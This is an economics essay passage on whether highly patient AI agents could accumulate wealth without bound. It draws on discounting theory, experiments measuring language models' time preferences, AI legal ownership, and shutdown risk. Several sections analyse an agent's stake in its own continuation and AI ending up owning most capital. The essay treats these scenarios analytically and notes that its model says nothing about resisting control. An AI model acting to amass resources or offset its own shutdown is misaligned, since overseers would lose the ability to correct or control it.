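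A patient saver in a small country can also keep earning a high return by investing abroad. If the country can lend to the rest of the world at 4 percent, the saver invests abroad once returns at home fall below that, and their wealth keeps growing. This lasts only until they own enough of the world's capital to lower the world return.

New arrivals can also keep the most patient households from owning all the capital. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy where new households keep arriving without any wealth. The most patient households own all the capital in some cases, but less patient households hold some of it in others.

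Even where the return must eventually fall, it can take a very long time to do so. Ramsey wrote that it "may be centuries before equilibrium is reached", because people cannot save a great deal in a short time. Blume and Easley's model gives an idea of how long. With fixed total income, logarithmic utility and no disagreement about probabilities, each year's return factor is 1 divided by the average β, weighted by each group's share of spending. The table is for a saver who has β = 0.99 and starts with 1 percent of total spending, while everyone else has β = 0.95.

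| Year | Patient saver's share of spending | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 38% | 3.6% |
| 150 | 83% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 97% | 1.1% |

For the first 50 years, the patient saver's spending grows by about 4 percent a year and the return hardly changes. With γ = 2, each stage takes roughly twice as long. A saver who starts with a millionth of total spending instead of a hundredth would need about 335 years to reach half of total spending with logarithmic utility, and about 670 years with γ = 2.

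## Whether highly patient AI agents would fall outside the bounded case

The savers in these theorems live forever and never change their discount factor. No person fits that description, but an AI agent might come closer. An agent here means an AI system that acts on its own, for example by trading or paying for services. The argument that such an agent's wealth would grow without bound needs five premises:

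1. The agent discounts the future so little that βR is at least 1, or that Þ is at least G.
2. It owns resources and earns R on them.
3. It always gains from spending more.
4. It expects to last.
5. R stays high as its holdings grow.

The two tests in the first premise can disagree for an AI agent, because its pay may fall. Suppose newer systems do the same work for 20 percent less each year, so that G is 0.8. An agent with β = 0.96, R = 1.04 and γ = 2 has a Þ of 0.999, which is above G. The ratio of its wealth to its income can then rise forever while its wealth shrinks, so βR is the more useful test for such an agent.

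### Reasons to expect patience, and a reason to doubt it

People who expect AI agents to be patient often point to the agents' long lifespans. CryptoSlate's *When immortal AIs start saving in Bitcoin forever*, for example, describes hypothetical machine treasuries that never lose their keys, tolerate long waits and rarely close their positions. This trade-press speculation confuses long life with patience. A long life removes one reason to discount, but an agent that lasts a thousand years could still weight next year's results at only 0.9 of this year's.

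*Myopia and Discounting* gives a reason for doubt that applies even to an agent with no impatience. The agent must still estimate what future events will be worth, and its simulations of them are noisy. It therefore blends each estimate with a prior guess, relying more on the guess for more distant events. On average this lowers its estimates of distant benefits, so it acts as if it discounted them. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the weight on a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + at), where a is larger when the simulations are noisier. With a at 0.05, the weight is 0.95 after one year and 0.5 after twenty. Better forecasting would lower a, so more capable agents might act more patiently without caring any more about the future.

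### What language models choose

Researchers have measured time discounting in language models by asking them to choose between money now and money later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-question test that fits the formula x/(1 + kd) to the answers, where x is the sum, d is the delay in days and a higher k means steeper discounting. The models' k was below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the human controls' 0.013. At a delay of 180 days, a dollar is worth about 30 cents to the human controls and between 56 and 77 cents to the models. The models look more patient than people, but a saver who discounted future utility this way would still have βR far below 1.

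The same team found that these preferences are unstable. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient but an 8-billion-parameter one more patient. In another test, the team offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. Frontier models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the coherent choice at least 95 percent of the time. About half the time, the small Qwen model that the team studied most closely picked the money that would arrive too late.

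*EconEvals* (2025) tests 16 models, the newest from November 2025, and finds much lower discount rates. Its prompt asks the model to choose, for a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time. They found the yearly interest rate that best fits each model's answers and calculated a reliability score, which equals 1 when the fit is perfect. The last column of the table shows βR at a return of 4 percent, assuming the fitted rate reflects pure impatience.

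| Model | Fitted yearly rate | Rate at one month | Rate at five years | Reliability | βR at a 4% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 | 1.00 |

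At a 4 percent return, only two of the 16 models, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, would have a βR above 1, and both would exceed it only slightly. At 10 percent, 14 of the 16 would have a βR above 1. The answers are fairly robust to small changes in the prompt. When the researchers added one of 36 names for the user, the choice of model still explained 97.9 percent of the variation in the fitted rate.

Other tests found less consistency. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on choices between $11 to $80 soon and roughly $25 to $85 later. For most models, including several that reason before answering, the tendency to wait did not vary with the delay and the reward in the way discounting implies. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries. The models clustered at the patient end, but four had an implied discount factor above 1, which would mean giving later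 years more weight than earlier ones.

In *LLM economicus?* (2024), by contrast, every model discounted more steeply than people do. Newer models therefore look more patient than older ones, although the tests also changed.

### Whether those answers reveal a discount factor

Choices between sums of money are a poor guide to β. Someone who can borrow and lend at 4 percent should prefer $105 next year to $100 now, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against the $105 and have about $101 to spend today. Savers with β = 0.5 and β = 0.999 should therefore make the same choice. A discount rate of about 5 percent fitted to a model's choices may reflect only typical interest rates.

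The models' explanations support the same conclusion. In one trial in *EconEvals*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month for $100 now. It explained that the user might need the cash, that the payer might default and that $5 was not worth the trouble, and none of these reasons involves giving future utility less weight.

The answers may also describe someone else's preferences. The *EconEvals* prompt has the model decide on a user's behalf, so it tests advice. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model explains its answer by saying that it estimated a discount rate common in experiments on people and had no use for money itself. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence, but this one is plausible because the training data contain a lot of writing about human impatience.

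Behaviour might be more informative than questionnaires. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) put models in a simulated job search, where they had to accept an offer or wait for a better one. The models' choices imply a discount rate, but sometimes no consistent set of preferences fits those choices.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) directly compared the two methods for attitudes to other people and the environment. Three models answered 15 standard tests and then played three games about shared resources. Without instructions about what to value, the models valued a partner's gains as much as their own in the tests but gave them almost no weight in the games. Choices in one game helped predict choices in another, though.

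Their analysis also shows that poor planning is easy to mistake for impatience, because an agent that looks only one step ahead behaves exactly like one with a discount factor of zero. A better test of patience would give an agent a budget to invest and spend over many rounds, and measure its planning separately.

Developers may be able to change a model's default preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained an open model to show a chosen level of risk aversion and came close to their targets. For time preference, Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a signal to a model's internal activity while it answered, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same technique to questions about taking money now or later, and reports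 that it works even though the signal came from other kinds of questions. So whether an agent meets the first premise is partly a design decision. Present models do not clearly meet it, but these experiments do not rule out an agent with a β of 0.999.

### Whether an AI agent can own anything

*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) explains that the law generally treats AI systems as tools and holds the companies that make them responsible. Brakel opposes any change. Legislators in several US states have moved to prohibit AI personhood, and in a June 2026 poll 77 percent of registered voters wanted AI always to remain a tool under human control. By contrast, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has outlined the idea of "non-human corporations".

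Delaware has proposed an intermediate arrangement, an "artificial intelligence company" with an AI agent as its day-to-day manager (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). At the agent's direction, the company could hold and sell property, take on obligations and sue. Both writers have a stake in the plan, since Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and Nay runs the firm leading the project.

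Even this proposal falls well short of the second premise. Each company needs a member, a person or another legal entity, who must keep it adequately funded. The company can operate only inside a supervised trial, cannot do banking, and can be suspended or dissolved if officials object. The programme ends after 30 months, and in that time money earning 4 percent a year grows by about 10 percent.

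Agents already move money through cryptocurrency wallets, where whoever has the keys controls the money. BlockEden.xyz's *When AI Agents Own Assets* (2026), a company blog post, cites a report by the platform Virtuals Protocol that more than 18,000 agents had completed 1.77 million paid jobs and produced $479 million of "agentic GDP", or about $270 a job. These figures are self-reported, and the $479 million appears to measure business activity, not savings. da Costa's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* describes an agent called Manfred that reportedly did both. Neither source shows an agent keeping and reinvesting its own profits for long.

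For the saving problem, who decides how much to spend matters more than who legally owns the money. If a human owner can withdraw the money, the owner's discount factor is the relevant one. But an owner could put a fortune in trust and have an AI agent reinvest nearly all of the returns. The fund would then grow as though a very patient saver owned it, even if the agent owned nothing and had no preferences about time. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that committing an AI agent to a policy may be much easier than committing a person to one.

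### Spending without satiation

The saver in the theorems always gains from spending more. For an AI agent, spending might mean buying computing power, paying people or funding a cause, and many goals would need only a limited amount. An agent that can usefully spend at most $1 million a year needs $26 million at a 4 percent return. If it spends $1 million at the start of each year, the remaining $25 million grows back to $26 million by the end of the year.

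A limited goal removes the motive to accumulate but does not guarantee that wealth stays bounded. If this agent had $27 million, it would have no use for the last million. Left to grow at 4 percent a year, that million would become about $50 million after a century. To keep the agent's wealth bounded, someone has to tell it to give away or return what it does not need.

An agent that aims to produce as much of something as possible, and values every unit equally, is at the opposite extreme. Its utility is close to linear, so if it is patient enough for βR to exceed 1, it has no best plan and keeps postponing its spending. If βR is even slightly below 1, an agent with exactly linear utility spends everything immediately. Saving indefinitely while spending grows steadily requires utility with a curvature between these extremes, such as γ = 2.

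The available measurements suggest that AI models' utility has some curvature. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks, such as one averaging 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 and another averaging 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20. All twelve were risk averse. But the order of the options and the presence of an irrelevant third option affected how strongly they preferred one investment to another. The experiment also cannot show how curved their utility would be at enormous wealth, and that curvature determines whether wealth diverges.

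### Shutdown as extra discounting

If an agent cares only about what it does itself, a chance of being shut down lowers its discount factor as the risk of death lowers a person's. The factor falls from β to βs, where s is the agent's chance of surviving another year. With β = 0.999 and s = 0.95, the effective discount factor is 0.949, so βsR is about 0.99 at a 4 percent return and 1.04 at 10 percent. The table gives βsR for other survival chances.

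| Chance of surviving each year | Average remaining life | βR at a 4% return | βR at a 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 years | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| 95% | 20 years | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 10 years | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 2 years | 0.52 | 0.55 |

At a 4 percent return, a shutdown risk of just under 4 percent a year is enough to bring βR below 1. At a 10 percent return, the threshold is about 9 percent a year.

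Current models rarely last long enough to pass this test. *EconEvals* began testing Gemini 1.5 Pro in the winter of 2024–25, but Google had retired the model before a further experiment in January 2026. Brakel mentions the campaign to save OpenAI's GPT-4o and a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet attended by more than a hundred people. An agent with β = 0.999 and an average remaining life of two years would need a return above 100 percent a year for βR to reach 1.

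An agent whose successors share its goals need not discount the future for its own replacement. If it wants to cure a disease, it has no reason to care whether it or a later model spends the money. It need only discount for the chance that the money stops serving the goal. Suppose developers have a 50 percent chance of replacing the agent each year, and one replacement in ten has different goals. The chance that the money stops serving the goal is then 5 percent a year, so βR is again 0.99 at a 4 percent return. If one replacement in a hundred has different goals, βR is 1.03.

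This reply is sound only if the successor inherits the assets as well as the goals, and developers often replace a model because they want a different one. The reply also doesn't apply to an agent that values its own activity. Such an agent could, in principle, cancel the effect of shutdown risk by buying an annuity, as a mortal saver can. But the insurer would need to define when an AI agent has ended, which is difficult if someone can restart it or run another copy.

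### Returns when AI can do the work

In an economy where capital needs workers, a very patient saver eventually drives the return down until βR is 1 or less. Trammell and Patel argue that advanced AI would prevent this, because once robots could do every job, extra capital would stay productive however much of it there was. They expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be "many times higher than 5%". They also expect nearly everything to end up in the hands of savers who start rich, save the most, take suitable risks and can commit to doing so.

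Their argument is about what happens once AI makes capital a close enough substitute for labor. They don't claim that the economy works like this now, and they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which finds that, at least in the United States, capital is not a close enough substitute.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that easier substitution is not enough for capital to grow without bound. The return on capital after depreciation must also always stay above what savers require, however much capital there is. Albrecht puts the required return at perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. Scarce land could push the return below that, and so could fast technical progress, which makes machines obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a depreciation rate of 30 percent a year for the processors that run AI, compared with the traditional 5 to 10 percent for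 capital in general.

How much this objection limits an AI agent depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose an extra $100 of capital always produces at least $15 a year, however much capital there already is. If depreciation on that $100 is $5 a year, the net return never falls below 10 percent, and both ordinary savers and patient agents keep accumulating. If depreciation is $12, the net return can fall to 3 percent. Savers who require 4 percent then stop, but an agent with β = 0.999 requires only 0.1 percent and keeps accumulating. If that agent also faces a 5 percent yearly risk of shutdown, it requires 5.4 percent and stops before those savers do. If depreciation is $30, the net return can fall below zero, and nobody accumulates forever.

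Competition, rather than technology, could also produce high returns. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* models households whose share of future AI labor depends on their wealth, so they save heavily to secure more of it. Interest rates could rise to between 10 and 16 percent, although no household ends up relatively better off. At those rates, even an agent with a 5 percent yearly risk of shutdown would have a βR between 1.04 and 1.10. But households own the AI in this model, so the model supports the fifth premise while assuming that the second is false.

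None of these writers gives a strong reason to think that high returns would last forever. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive no more than about 5 percent of income today, and expect that share to approach 100 percent if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world. More machines would then add little without more land or energy. Trammell and Patel think this may be a long way off, so the fifth premise could hold for a long time but fail in the end.

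### If every premise holds

An agent that met all five conditions would fall outside the bounded case. With β = 0.999, γ = 2 and a constant return of 10 percent, its wealth would eventually grow by about 4.8 percent a year. At that return, βR exceeds 1 for anyone with a β above 0.91, so the wealth of many ordinary savers would also grow without bound if they or their heirs kept to their plans. For families with β = 0.96 and the same γ, wealth would grow by 2.8 percent a year.

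The agent's share of total wealth would rise because of the gap between these rates. If it started with 1 percent of the total and such families owned the rest, it would own half after about 230 years. Raising everyone's return would not speed this up, since it would help the families by the same proportion. With a 5 percent yearly risk of shutdown, the agent's wealth would still grow without bound for as long as the agent survived, but by only 2.2 percent a year, so its share would shrink.

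A comment below Trammell and Patel's essay predicts that AIs will end up owning nearly all capital because they will have better information than people. This argument depends on AIs earning higher returns, so it could be right even if they are no more patient than people.

The saving model also implies nothing by itself about whether an agent would seize resources or resist human control. Its saver gets rich only by spending less than it could and investing the rest at market prices. It cannot steal, lobby or evade shutdown, and its chance of survival is fixed. Predicting whether a real agent would try to change its chance of survival requires a theory of what else the agent can do and what its training has taught it to avoid.
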